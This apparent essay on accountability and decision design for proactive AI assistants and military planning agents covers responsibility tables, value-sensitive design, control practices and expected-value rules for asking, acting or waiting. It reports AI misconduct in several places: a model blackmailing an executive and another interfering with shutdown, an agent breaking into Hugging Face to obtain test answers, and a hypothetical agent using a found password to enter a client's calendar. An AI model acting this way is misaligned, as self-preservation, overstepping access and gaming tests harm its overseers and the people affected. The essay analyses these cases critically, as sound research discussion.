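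It is fairer to treat the assistant as equipment, and ask who decided to connect it to the drone crews and what that person knew, than to hold the commander responsible regardless. If the decision came from a procurement office or a higher headquarters, those officials should answer for it. Holding the commander responsible would make other commanders careful, but it would punish her for something she had no chance to prevent and give others a motive to hide near misses.

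Her position changes after the first warning. If the assistant had sent an unexplained message on Monday and she had left the connection in place, she could have foreseen another on Tuesday. The alerts before the Hugging Face break-in are important for the same reason. An organisation therefore shouldn't be able to protect its senior people by keeping reports from them, and staff must have a duty to report every unrequested act up the chain of command.

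The state remains answerable even if no individual is guilty. Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. But compensation from a treasury puts little pressure on the person who approved the next connection, so individual duties are still necessary.

The table below shows one way to divide the duties for the consultant's assistant and the major's. Each person should accept their duties in writing before the agent starts work. The duties in the last two rows depend on records of what the agent did.

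| Duty | Consultant's assistant | Brigade's staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test what it does unasked and pass on the results | Developer | Developer and the army's testing unit |
| Decide what it may start by itself | The firm; the consultant may narrow this further | Brigade commander, within limits set by higher headquarters |
| Watch it, act on warnings and stop it | A named manager at the firm | The major, or a named deputy when she is off duty |
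| Explain its acts to people it harms | The same manager | Brigade commander |
| Repair the harm and pay | The firm, which may recover the cost from the developer if the model was at fault | The state |
| Accept personal blame | Anyone who neglected a duty above or ignored a warning | Anyone who did so, at whatever rank |

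## Turning values into requirements

In ethics-centred design, a team states its ethical values at the start and traces each one to a requirement that the agent can pass or fail. Without such requirements, a manager responsible for deciding what the consultant's assistant may start by itself will get little help from the firm's brochure. It probably promises respect, care and privacy, but nobody can test software against a word like "respect".

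To turn values into requirements, a team lists everyone the agent could affect, finds out what those people value, looks for conflicts, writes requirements that settle the conflicts, and links each requirement to a test. A team that starts by writing requirements tends to choose whatever it can already measure.

### Where the steps come from

The oldest source is value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards. A team using it works out what a value such as privacy means in a particular setting, studies the people affected, and examines which technical features support or hinder it. The method covers users and also indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it. When the assistant cancels a meeting, the client is an indirect stakeholder, and so is the child whose school appointment caused the clash. Scott Shambaugh was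 one too, since he never used the agent that attacked him.

*Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021) is an opinion by CNPEN, a French national committee on digital ethics that took up the subject at the prime minister's request. The committee endorses "ethics by design" and warns that desirable values, such as efficiency and transparency, can conflict in a concrete situation. It wants people to settle such conflicts case by case, in proportion to what is at stake. Most chatbots of the time answered users with strategies their developers had fixed in advance. An agent that acts on its own initiative can meet a new conflict when there is nobody to consult, so its designer has to settle common conflicts beforehand.

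In the same month, September 2021, the engineers' association IEEE published the standard IEEE 7000. An organisation that follows it describes how people will use a system, asks stakeholders about their values, ranks the values and turns them into "ethical value requirements". It then treats each way the system could fail to meet a requirement as a risk to reduce, and keeps a record linking every requirement to the value behind it. The International Organization for Standardization adopted the text in 2022. IEEE 7000 prescribes a process but doesn't set the content of the requirements, so a firm could follow it and still let its assistant interrupt people forty times a day.

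In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) adapt value-sensitive design to conversational agents. They cite earlier studies that found more than 80 documents with guidelines for AI systems and more than 300 guidelines for voice interfaces, and argue that such advice is often too abstract to use. Their framework brings an agent's developers together with its users and other stakeholders for three design activities, supported by a guidebook, worksheets and decks of cards. Each activity has to draw out what the stakeholders value. It also has to produce something that helps engineers build the agent, because otherwise they tend to see the exercise as extra work.

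Sadek and colleagues prefer to ask people about their values rather than start from a ready-made list, partly because developers' values can differ from those of the people their systems affect. But workshop participants are mostly users. A firm can invite its consultants fairly easily, but their clients may not want to spend an afternoon on the firm's software, and the firm is unlikely to think of inviting the children.

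Even a well-run workshop will miss choices that don't look ethical. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and applied their arguments to agents that write software. Such an agent may decide how long a program keeps personal data, or whether a new screen works for blind users, while completing an ordinary task. The developer who approves the code may not notice these choices. Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams name the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a human, and that each piece of work come with a list of every choice the task did not specify. The consultant's assistant could include such a list in its weekly summary.

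### Respect for the user's judgement

Suppose the consultant's firm has 200 staff, wants the assistant to respect their judgement, and asks them what that would mean. A senior accountant resents explanations of value-added tax, but a trainee would welcome them. Respect and safety conflict in the answer from the consultant who takes warfarin, because she doesn't want comments on her health but would want to know about a dangerous combination of medicines even if she hadn't asked.

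The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), puts a norm between the value and the requirement. The norm is what honouring the value involves in a given setting. In European rules for caged laying hens, the value is animal welfare, the norm is enough room to move, and the requirement is at least 750 square centimetres of cage per hen. Each step makes the value more exact and easier to dispute, since someone who cares about hens may agree with the norm but think 750 square centimetres is far too small.

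For the assistant, the norm could be that it leaves decisions about people's own lives to them unless they ask for help. The firm can turn this into a rule on unsolicited advice:

- The assistant may state a fact from the user's records and ask one question about it.
- It may not recommend what she should do about her health, money or relationships unless she has asked for advice on that subject.
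- If the records point to serious physical danger, it must name the danger and suggest whom to consult.

Under this rule, the assistant may tell the consultant that her £20,000 has earned nothing since May and ask whether she has plans for it, but it may not suggest a fund. It must still warn her about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The firm should record why it made the exception, or an engineer may later mistake it for an inconsistency and remove it.

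The rule also needs a limit on how often the assistant may break it. The firm might allow forbidden recommendations in at most 2% of unrequested messages. An assistant that sent 1,000 such messages a month, ten of them with a forbidden recommendation, would pass at 1%. One that sent 100, three of them with a forbidden recommendation, would fail at 3%, even though it gave fewer forbidden recommendations. If the limit were instead five forbidden recommendations a month across the whole staff, the first assistant would fail and the second would pass.

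An assistant that never spoke would also meet the first limit, so the firm needs a second, such as requiring the assistant to give the warning in at least 95 of 100 staged cases of serious danger. These figures are illustrative. Once the firm writes down its own, the staff who asked for respect can see how much of it they are getting.

The assistant could stay within both limits and still defeat their purpose. For example, "Have you thought about moving that £20,000 into a fund?" is phrased as a question but works as a recommendation. The firm can rewrite the rule to cover leading questions, but it should also go back to the staff and ask whether the messages feel respectful. If forbidden recommendations fall but complaints don't, the firm has been counting the wrong thing. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure whether a finished system embodies a value.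 For their own framework, they propose interviewing workshop participants and surveying the intended users.

### Protection of civilians

For the brigade's planning assistant, even the first two steps are difficult. The people with the most at stake live near the crossroads, and the army can't invite them to a workshop. Aid workers, former residents and officers who deal with civilians can only partly represent them.

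The design team also has to start from a legal minimum that is not open to negotiation. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Values can still conflict above that minimum, for example when a slower route would keep the fighting away from a village but expose the major's soldiers to fire for another hour.

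A more accurate assistant won't necessarily protect anyone. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, the global commission on military AI that the Dutch foreign ministry launched, finds little empirical evidence so far that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. The commission describes several techniques that a design team can turn into requirements. The team can have the system flag hard choices, in which no option is clearly better, and leave them to a person. It can give operators "defeaters", which are signals or outside evidence that let them question or override an output. The commission also wants systems to alert a human when an unexpected situation may threaten the lives of protected people.

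The table applies these ideas to the major's assistant. Its first row follows the cadet study's recommendation to show competing values together. The numbers are again illustrative.

| What protection involves | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The major sees the cost to civilians together with a plan's benefits | One screen shows expected civilian deaths, expected losses among her soldiers and the military purpose | Every plan, without exception |
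| News of civilians in danger reaches her in time | A warning names any report that places civilians at a listed target | 95 of 100 planted reports within two minutes, and at most three false warnings a shift |
| She can challenge an estimate | Each estimate carries its source, its age and a range | Reviewers can trace 99 of 100 sampled estimates |
| Hard choices stay with her | The assistant makes no recommendation when no plan is clearly better | It agrees with a panel of officers and lawyers in 90 of 100 cases |

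The limit in the first row is easy to check, but meeting it only shows that the numbers are on the screen, and the purpose was to stop the order of the arguments from deciding the outcome. A better test would be to show the same plans to two groups of officers, with the columns in opposite orders. If 60% of one group chose the slower route and only 42% of the other did, the layout would still be influencing their choices. But if each officer judged one plan, an army would need nearly 800 officers in each group to estimate the difference to within five percentage points, so a team should check that such a measurement is feasible before setting a five-point limit.

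The wording of the last row obscures a disagreement about values. Officers and lawyers may disagree about when one plan is "clearly better". A panel of officers alone would probably find fewer hard choices than one that included an aid worker, so choosing the panel is part of setting the requirement.

### From research to retirement

Before the major reads a plan, other people have made many of the choices that shape her decision. Developers selected the training data, an official decided what the screen would show, and an instructor decided whether she would ever practise without the assistant. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) argue that human control therefore can't rely only on the final steps before an attack. Armed forces have to build it in before development begins and keep working on it until they review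 the system after use.

In notes for UN talks in Geneva, Bode (2026) describes control as nominal when an officer has the final say over a target but lacks the time, information or mental capacity to use it. The officer's presence when the system is used therefore does not guarantee control. Bode recommends giving users ways to cross-check and contest a system's output, and channels for sending their objections to its developers.

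Forty-nine specialists from around the world helped write the AutoPractices Project's toolkit *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). The toolkit defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that changes how people use it. It sets out practices for nine stages of a system's life. Before development, for example, political and military leaders should state where the system may not be used and ask whether relying on it would erode human skills. After use, reviewers should compare what happened with the original risk assessment and decide whether to update, pause or retire the system.

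The table's first requirement shows why the early stages matter. If the army asks for it before development, the developers have to find a way to estimate civilian deaths for every plan. If a legal adviser asks for it after delivery, the assistant may have no such estimates, and the new column the major sees will contain no reliable figures.

GC REAIM calls this approach "responsibility by design". It asks states to map who is responsible at each stage and to keep audit trails covering the training data, the model's settings, later software changes and the points at which people intervened. It also wants staff to report incidents, and it wants commanders' intentions to be on record before a system enters service. When an army retires a system, GC REAIM requires it to erase data and decide whether to reuse any components. The commission also calls for a legally binding agreement to keep decisions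 to use nuclear weapons under human control, and for a permanent international dialogue on military AI.

These documents agree closely, but they are not independent. Bode led the AutoPractices Project, was the first author of the 2025 article and sat on GC REAIM's expert advisory group. The toolkit is based on its participants' recommendations, which are good evidence of practitioners' concerns but weaker evidence of what works. Spreading duties over nine stages could bring back the problem of many hands, with people at each stage relying on those at the next to catch their mistakes. GC REAIM's map of responsibilities helps only if someone can still halt the system at the end.

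The AutoPractices Project expects that some of its practices will have to change for agents that act without direct human guidance. The part of its definition about deciding in time is the hardest to meet when an agent acts on its own initiative. The major can't deliberate about a message to a drone crew if she doesn't know that the assistant is about to send it.

### Limits outside the agent or judgement inside it

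The firm can enforce its rule on unsolicited financial advice with a filter that blocks forbidden messages before they reach the user, or the developer can train the model until it seldom generates them. A crude filter for messages about money would also block a warning that a thief was emptying the consultant's account. A model with good judgement would send that warning, but nobody can list in advance what else it would send.

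The philosopher James Moor supplied a vocabulary for this choice in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), which distinguishes four kinds of ethical machine:

- An ethical-impact agent has good or bad effects, whatever its makers had in mind. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in camel races in Qatar.
- An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers ruled out bad outcomes. An aircraft's autopilot keeps passengers safe without any representation of why their safety matters.
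- An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do.
- A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that people usually attribute to a human adult.

A filter makes the assistant an implicit ethical agent at most. Training it to weigh reasons moves it towards the explicit kind, but a language model's values are spread across billions of learned numbers, so an engineer can't read them as they could read written rules. GC REAIM describes a technique for building implicit agents. Designers enclose a system in a "moral operational design domain", a set of limits it can't leave, much as some aircraft controls block a manoeuvre that would stall the plane.

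Boland (2025) argues in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* that agents should be built to exercise ethical judgement. Capable agents will face situations in which every option harms someone, as in medical triage, and they may receive orders that conflict with a basic ethical principle. Obedience does not resolve either problem. Boland cites the principle from the Nuremberg trials that following orders does not excuse a person who had a moral choice, and proposes adapting professional ethical standards to train and assess agents. The argument is strongest for situations that no written rule covers, such as a request to find a faster route for ambulances carrying ammunition, which an assistant that only obeyed would carry out.

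Boland's evidence is weaker. He reads Claude's attempt to blackmail an executive in Anthropic's simulated company as a sign of emerging ethical reasoning, because the model's written reasoning weighed its assigned mission of promoting American competitiveness against its shutdown. He says the same of a Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown in seven of 100 runs. But an employee who blackmailed a colleague to promote American competitiveness would have reasoned badly, even if sincerely. A model's stated reasons also may not show what produced its behaviour.

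The blackmail also illustrates the main objection to such agents, which is that ethical judgement gives them more reasons to act unasked. A diary assistant that looks only for clashes has a reason to act only when two entries overlap. If it also weighs people's welfare, it can find reasons in a colleague's drinking, an intern's unpaid overtime or a client's odd tax return, all from the same inbox. Some of these reasons may be good, but if the assistant misjudges one occasion in 50, it will make about one mistake a year when it finds four occasions a month, and 24 when it finds 100.

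The Nuremberg principle covers only refusing to take part in a wrong, so it doesn't answer this objection. A soldier's duty to refuse to shoot prisoners doesn't give her the authority to arrest her colonel. Designers can likewise let an agent's ethical judgement narrow what it does, so that it may decline a task, ask a question or raise a concern with a named person, while requiring that the authority to do anything more come from people.

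This compromise can cause harm. Cheong and colleagues imagine a coding agent confined to one folder that finds an exposed password in a file outside it. They leave open whether the agent should fix the file, report it or stay within its instructions. One paper in their review would let an agent break a rule when the harm is low and the benefit to others is high. Under the compromise, the agent reports the password, and a thief may use it before anyone reads the report. Refusing can also hurt people, for instance if an agent suspects fraud and won't run the payroll the day before employees' rent is due.

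### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic relies more on judgement than on rules. Its earlier constitution for Claude was a list of separate principles. According to Fortune (2026), the company replaced it in January 2026 with a document that explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. Anthropic says this is because a model must apply broad principles to exercise good judgement in new situations.

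Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, concede that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for manipulators to evade. They favour rules where mistakes would be severe or where judgement may not be robust enough. For now, they also rank not undermining human oversight above acting ethically, because training is imperfect and a model could be confident and wrong. The January text asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, but it sets a higher standard for what Claude does uninstructed than for what it is asked to do. It also asks Claude, for the time being, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. This is close to letting an agent use its judgement to restrict its actions but not to expand them.

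OpenAI starts with who has the authority to instruct a model. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, contains the ranking that puts the consultant's instructions third. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants models to obey developers and users except in specific categories, stay within bounds, and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in the details of a vague instruction while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Much unrequested action arises in those details, since an instruction like "Keep my week manageable" leaves nearly everything to fill in. The company also says that it does not intend to optimise responses for revenue or for time spent without benefit to the user, which matters for an agent that could start conversations merely to keep people talking.

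Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the most restrictive. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown and let a task fail if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule. An agent that followed this code would not have broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. But Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

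A firm that chooses a model also gets the defaults its developer trained into it, which may conflict with the firm's requirements. For example, a model trained to volunteer useful information may keep making the financial suggestions that the consultant's firm has forbidden. The documents also describe only intended behavior, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as theirs describes.

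### Whether trained values carry over

The case for building judgement into a model depends on whether good values it learns in one setting carry over to another. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then put the model itself into fictional dilemmas. Its misconduct on that test fell almost to zero, although advising someone is a different task from acting. Training on documents about the constitution, or on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the model's score on it, but its results in separate audits did not improve similarly.

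The last result should caution anyone who buys an assistant because of its test scores. If the developer trained the model on cases much like the firm's 100 staged dangers, a score of 95 is weak evidence of how the assistant will handle the next danger. The firm should therefore keep some of its cases secret.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, in which some methods generalized and one didn't. Lindsey's account is also an admission against Anthropic's interest, which makes it more credible.

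Training can also carry over in unwanted ways. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might start to act as if protecting itself mattered more than helping her. The firm's exception for dangerous medicines is similar, because it tells the assistant to suggest whom to consult. A separate program that checks pharmacy orders for dangerous combinations could apply the exception without affecting the model's character.

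Cheong and colleagues point out that an ethical instruction in an agent's configuration file records what a team wants but doesn't make the agent comply. They recommend pairing instructions with automatic checks where possible and referring the remaining choices to a person, though they have not tried this with working teams. The consultant's firm could write its rule on unsolicited advice into the assistant's instructions and have a second program check each unrequested message before she sees it.

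## Deciding when the agent may speak or act

A filter on unsolicited advice only blocks forbidden messages, so the agent needs another way to decide whether a permitted one is worth sending. The consultant's assistant is allowed to tell her about Thursday's clash, but it still has to choose between telling her now, drafting a message to the client, and waiting to see whether the problem resolves itself. Its guess about what she needs may also be wrong. One method is to assign a value to each option's possible outcomes, weight each value by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total.

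### The expected-benefit rule

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied this method to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program, LookOut, read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Based on this estimate, it opened her calendar, offered to open it, or did nothing. Horvitz's rule is that a program should take the initiative only when the expected value to the user is higher than that of doing nothing.

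Let p be the probability that the user wants the program to act. Let b be what she gains if it acts when she wants it to, and c what she loses if it acts when she doesn't. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, that is, when p is above the threshold c ÷ (b + c). If she is deep in other work, an unwanted interruption harms her more, so c and the threshold rise. If she is in a hurry, she gains more from timely help, so b rises and the threshold falls.

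Tang and colleagues extend the comparison to silence, asking, assisting and acting. They define Q as the total value of a choice, meaning its immediate effect plus the value of the best choices still open afterwards. The immediate effect includes benefits to the task and longer-term benefits the user would endorse, minus the downsides of interruption, questions, errors and lost privacy. They define Δ (delta) as the Q of the best permitted alternative minus the Q of silence. The agent intervenes only if Δ is above zero, so it stays silent when the two are equal.

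Suppose the assistant has noticed the clash, and p is now the probability that the consultant needs help moving the client review. She doesn't need it if, for example, her husband has agreed to go to the school. The points in the table are illustrative. Asking takes 1 point of her attention, and if she needs help, her answer leads to help worth 5 points. A correct action is worth 8 points because it saves her the delay and the explanation.

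| Choice | Value if she doesn't need help | Value if she does | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.20 |
| Ask | −1 | 4 | −1 + 5p | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Assist with a draft | −2 | 6 | −2 + 8p | 0.33 to 0.80 |
| Act by cancelling | −10 | 8 | −10 + 18p | above 0.80 |

The expected value of an option is its average result over many similar occasions. For acting, it is −10 × (1 − p) + 8 × p, or −10 + 18p. The best choice changes where the expected values of two options are equal. For example, an option with an expected value of −2 + 8p equals acting when p is 0.80.

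If the assistant can only stay silent or act, it should act whenever p is above 10 ÷ 18, or about 0.56. If it can also offer a draft, that threshold rises to 0.80, because a draft provides most of the benefit at much less risk. A designer who gives an agent no way to ask or draft therefore makes it act on weaker evidence.

Suppose the client is already thinking of leaving, so that a wrongful cancellation loses 100 points instead of 10, while a needed cancellation still gains 8. Acting is then worth −100 + 108p and is the best choice only when p is above 0.98.

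The probability that a user needs help is not enough to decide whether to offer it, because a badly written draft can be useless even to someone who needs one. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore also estimate the probability that the user would accept the offer. The higher the probability of need, the lower the probability of acceptance their system requires. If an unwanted offer is considered as bad as a missed need, the system requires a 50% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, and 80% when the probability of need is 25%. Acceptance is an imperfect sign of benefit, though, since a tired user may accept whatever is easiest.

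### When the agent is too confident

The assistant has to estimate p, and when a wrongful act carries a large penalty, a small error in the estimate can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose a wrongful cancellation loses 100 points and the assistant estimates p at 0.99. It calculates that acting is worth 6.92 points and assisting 5.92, so it cancels the review. But if the true probability is 0.90, acting is worth −2.8 points and assisting 5.2. If the assistant cancelled in 100 such clashes, it would gain 720 points from the 90 needed cancellations and lose 1,000 from the ten wrongful ones.

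An agent's estimates are calibrated if they match how often the estimated events happen. When the assistant estimates a 0.9 chance that the consultant needs help, the consultant should need it about 90% of the time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) defines miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. The expected-benefit rule depends on calibration, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) illustrates with someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, her expected daily benefits add up to the benefits she actually gets. If 25% is also the right threshold given how much she minds carrying an umbrella and getting wet, no other threshold would serve her better.

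Language models tend to be too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 short programming tasks it would solve. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps between confidence and success on longer programming tasks. One model gave its finished work an average 77% chance of being right, but was right 22% of the time. These studies measured confidence in solving a task, whereas p concerns what another person needs. Models are probably not much better calibrated about that, since they aren't given the correct answers about a stranger's needs.

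Engineers can correct some of this after training. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) describes an agent whose trigger produces a raw score, the logarithm of the odds that it should step in. The engineers divide this score by about 3.27 before converting it to a probability, which lowers 0.99 to 0.80 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. That agent steps in at 0.5, so the correction wouldn't change any of its decisions. The consultant's assistant has a threshold of 0.98, so the same correction would replace a cancellation with a draft. A single correction like this can't suit every case if the model is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

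Calibration also doesn't ensure that an agent can tell when its help is needed. Suppose the consultant needs help with 60% of clashes and the assistant estimates 0.6 for every one. The assistant is perfectly calibrated, but it always writes a draft and earns an average of 2.8 points per clash. An assistant that could tell which clashes required help would average 4.8. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-5.2 Codex. A statistical adjustment almost removed the gap between the model's stated confidence and its success rate, but the model was only slightly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures.

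Poor estimates can also make an adjustable threshold perform worse than a fixed one. Fu and colleagues compared their adjustable threshold, using uncalibrated estimates of need, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The adjustable threshold scored 70 out of 100 and the fixed one 81, on a measure that combines the share of offers people wanted with the share of needs the system caught.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can be calibrated at each step of a long task without being calibrated about the whole task. Suppose the assistant sends 40 messages to arrange a workshop, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 67%. If the errors all come from one misreading of the request, the chance is 99%. The figure for each message doesn't show which case applies.

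High thresholds are also hard to check. Even if the assistant made no mistakes, the developer would need about 150 cancellations to be 95% confident that it is right more than 98% of the time. If a wrongful cancellation carried a penalty of 1,000 points, the threshold would be 0.998, and the developer would need about 1,500 cancellations.

### What a question is worth

When an agent's estimate is uncertain, asking the user a question helps only if an answer could change what the agent does. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate the value of a question. The agent first calculates the value of its best choice now. It then calculates the value of its best choice after each possible answer and averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the increase from the first figure to the second, and the agent asks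 only if this exceeds the burden on the user.

A major orders the bridge road cleared before the convoy moves at six, and her assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means the morning. Sending the engineers at the right time gains 10 points, and sending them at the wrong time loses 30. Acting on the likelier reading therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so without an answer the assistant should send nobody, which scores 0. With an answer it gains 10 points, so asking is worth 10, far more than a moment of the major's attention. The assistant may be just as unsure which unit the convoy belongs to, but asking about that is worth nothing because the engineers would do the same work whatever she said. Tang and colleagues allow an exception for courtesy, which can give a question value even when the answer changes nothing.

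When an agent decides whether to ask a question, the stakes matter as much as its uncertainty. Dong and colleagues gave their agent 1 point for correctly guessing an animal and 10 for correctly diagnosing a patient. A question that raises the chance of being right by 20 percentage points is worth 0.2 points in the game and 2 in the diagnosis. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 80% would treat the two cases alike. Across guessing games, diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, their method, which accounts for the stakes, matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

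How easily the user can correct an agent also affects when it should ask questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that their agent asked less when a user could easily correct it afterwards, because the correction supplied the same information. In a household planning test without such corrections, the agent satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification at higher reasoning effort, so a designer can't assume that longer reasoning will lead a model to ask good questions.

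A wrong calendar label is much easier to correct than a wrongly cancelled meeting. Lin and colleagues similarly contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can undo, with emailing the wrong person, which it may not be able to undo.

An agent also has to distinguish between uncertainty caused by a hard task and uncertainty caused by a vague request, because asking the user a question mainly helps with the second. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report the two separately and ask for clarification when the request seemed too vague. Half the test tasks were missing details. On simulated household tasks, this method scored 73% higher, averaged over five models, than one that used a single confidence figure. The score combined whether models asked when necessary and whether they asked only when necessary.

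Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the consultant's old emails contain a record of which clients she never wants to move, and a search finds the record 60% of the time if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the record probably doesn't exist, so the second search has only a 17% chance and the third 8%. At some point the assistant should stop searching and ask her. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice when several agents share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. Each question delays the others, so an agent can't decide whether to ask from its own uncertainty alone.

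Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the reply. It can keep searching too, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know the odds of a successful search, so the reduction would probably be smaller in a real office.

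### What waiting is worth

The table gave silence a value of 0, which assumes that the assistant can't help later, but it usually can. Suppose p is 0.5 on Monday, so the best immediate choice is a draft worth 2 points. By Tuesday evening the family calendar will show who is going to the school. If the consultant does need help, the assistant can then cancel and gain 7 points, one fewer than on Monday because the client gets less notice. If she doesn't, it does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of 7, or 3.5 points, so the assistant should stay silent on Monday even though she may well need help. At half past two on Thursday, waiting is worth nothing because the client is already in a taxi.

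Waiting can also help when the user isn't ready for an offer. Horvitz recorded how long people spent reading an email before they turned to the calendar, and found that the time rose with the length of the message, then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. It could also learn an individual user's timing from how they worked.

Missing information becomes less useful once an agent has built on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. On one set of tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the missing detail was the goal, this rate was 78% if the agent received it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 40% if it never did. When the missing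 detail was which data to use, supplying it still helped until about halfway. Supplying it near the end lowered the rate to 25%, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but in their own programming tests, agents given a missing rule nine tenths of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% without it. Some of the groups were also small. The safer conclusion is that an agent should settle what the task is for before it starts, and can leave questions about materials until it has looked for them.

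Agents may struggle to learn the value of waiting from experience. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent gets a rejection when it makes a poor offer, but when it stays silent it often gets no sign of whether somebody needed help. If it learns only from accepted and rejected offers, it will favour moments when people tend to say yes and may overlook people who would have benefited.

### Objections to weighing costs and benefits

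All of this treats a harm as a number that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose the assistant could find a better time for the review by logging in to the client's calendar with a password from an old email. The designer scores the harm of this intrusion at 100 points. If keeping the client is worth 500, the assistant should log in. Scoring the harm at 1,000 would prevent that, but the assistant should still log in if the client were worth more than 1,000, so more valuable clients would have less privacy. If the client has a right to keep others out of his calendar, the consultant's gain doesn't count as a reason for entering it.

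If the assistant treated revealing something private as an infinite loss, it could never send anything. Nearly every message has some tiny chance of revealing something private, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss.

A defender of the method can reply that rights sometimes give way. For example, most people would let a paramedic search an unconscious stranger's phone for allergy information. That is a good argument against treating every right as absolute, but it doesn't show that convenience or profit can outweigh one. The law of armed conflict combines the two approaches. Its ban on targeting civilians is absolute, but the amount of incidental harm it allows depends on the military advantage. An assistant's message that shelling a crossroads would save more lives than it took is therefore relevant to whether the incidental harm is allowed, but it can't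 excuse targeting civilians.

Another objection is that whoever sets the numbers largely determines the agent's behaviour. Raising the penalty for a wrongful cancellation from 10 to 100 raised the threshold for acting from 0.80 to 0.98. If a company that profits from frequent conversations set the penalty for a question at 0.2 points instead of 1, the assistant would start asking when the chance that the consultant needed help was 4% instead of 20%. Dong and colleagues present their method as needing no tuning, but somebody still decided that a diagnosis was worth ten times as much as an animal and how large the penalty for each question was.

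Horvitz observes that setting a threshold directly implies a set of values, even if nobody writes them down. If the consultant's firm lets the assistant cancel a meeting only above 0.95 and otherwise has it write a draft, the firm is treating a wrongful cancellation as a loss of 40 points, given the other figures in the table. People can at least dispute values that are written down. LookOut's users could change the values or the thresholds, and Kaur, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, record similar demands that designers make an agent's values explicit and let users contest or refuse its initiatives. But the consultant may not know how bad a wrongly cancelled meeting would be for her, so in practice many users would keep the designer's default.

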